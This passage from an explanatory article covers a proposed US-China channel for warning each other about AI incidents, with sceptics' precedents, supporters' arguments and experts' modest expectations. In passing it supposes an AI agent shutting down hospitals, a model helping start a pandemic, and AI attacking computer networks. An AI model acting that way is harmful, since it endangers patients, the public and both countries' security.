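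Both countries also want AI for their armed forces. An honest incident report from one could show the other's military how well an AI model attacks computer networks. In formal models of AI races, knowing a rival's capabilities can make close competitors less careful.

The sceptics' best evidence is the record of earlier communication channels between the two governments. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, although the two presidents had a hotline. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries held talks on nuclear arms that November, but China chose not to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

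The Belgrade embassy bombing is an uncomfortable precedent because the AI channel is meant for such cases, in which one country has done harm by accident and urgently wants to explain. A channel between technical staff might work better than one between leaders, because an engineer can pass on a list of network addresses without a president having to decide whether taking the call would look weak.

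Supporters of a warning channel reply to sceptics that it doesn't require friendship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, and that naming contacts and classifying incidents beforehand would help clarify intentions early in a crisis. An agent that shuts down hospitals, or a model that helps somebody start a pandemic, could hurt both countries regardless of who built it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on other AI or nuclear issues.

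Few advocates expect more than this. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thinks dialogue can still help both governments understand the risks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, calls the notification mechanism easily achievable but points out that it doesn't involve the companies, which would be the first to know about most accidents.

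American willingness to hold talks may also be temporary. Bessent linked the talks to the American lead in AI, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve them. If Chinese models caught up, Washington might lose interest when the two rivals were closely matched and most needed to avoid a misunderstanding. Officials therefore have a reason to make the talks routine while the United States is still ahead.

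The two militaries are already trying something similar. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. Progress on a written agreement to prevent accidents has been slow. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two sides should get into the habit of talking over the AI channel before anything goes wrong. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline developed that habit by sending each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature.
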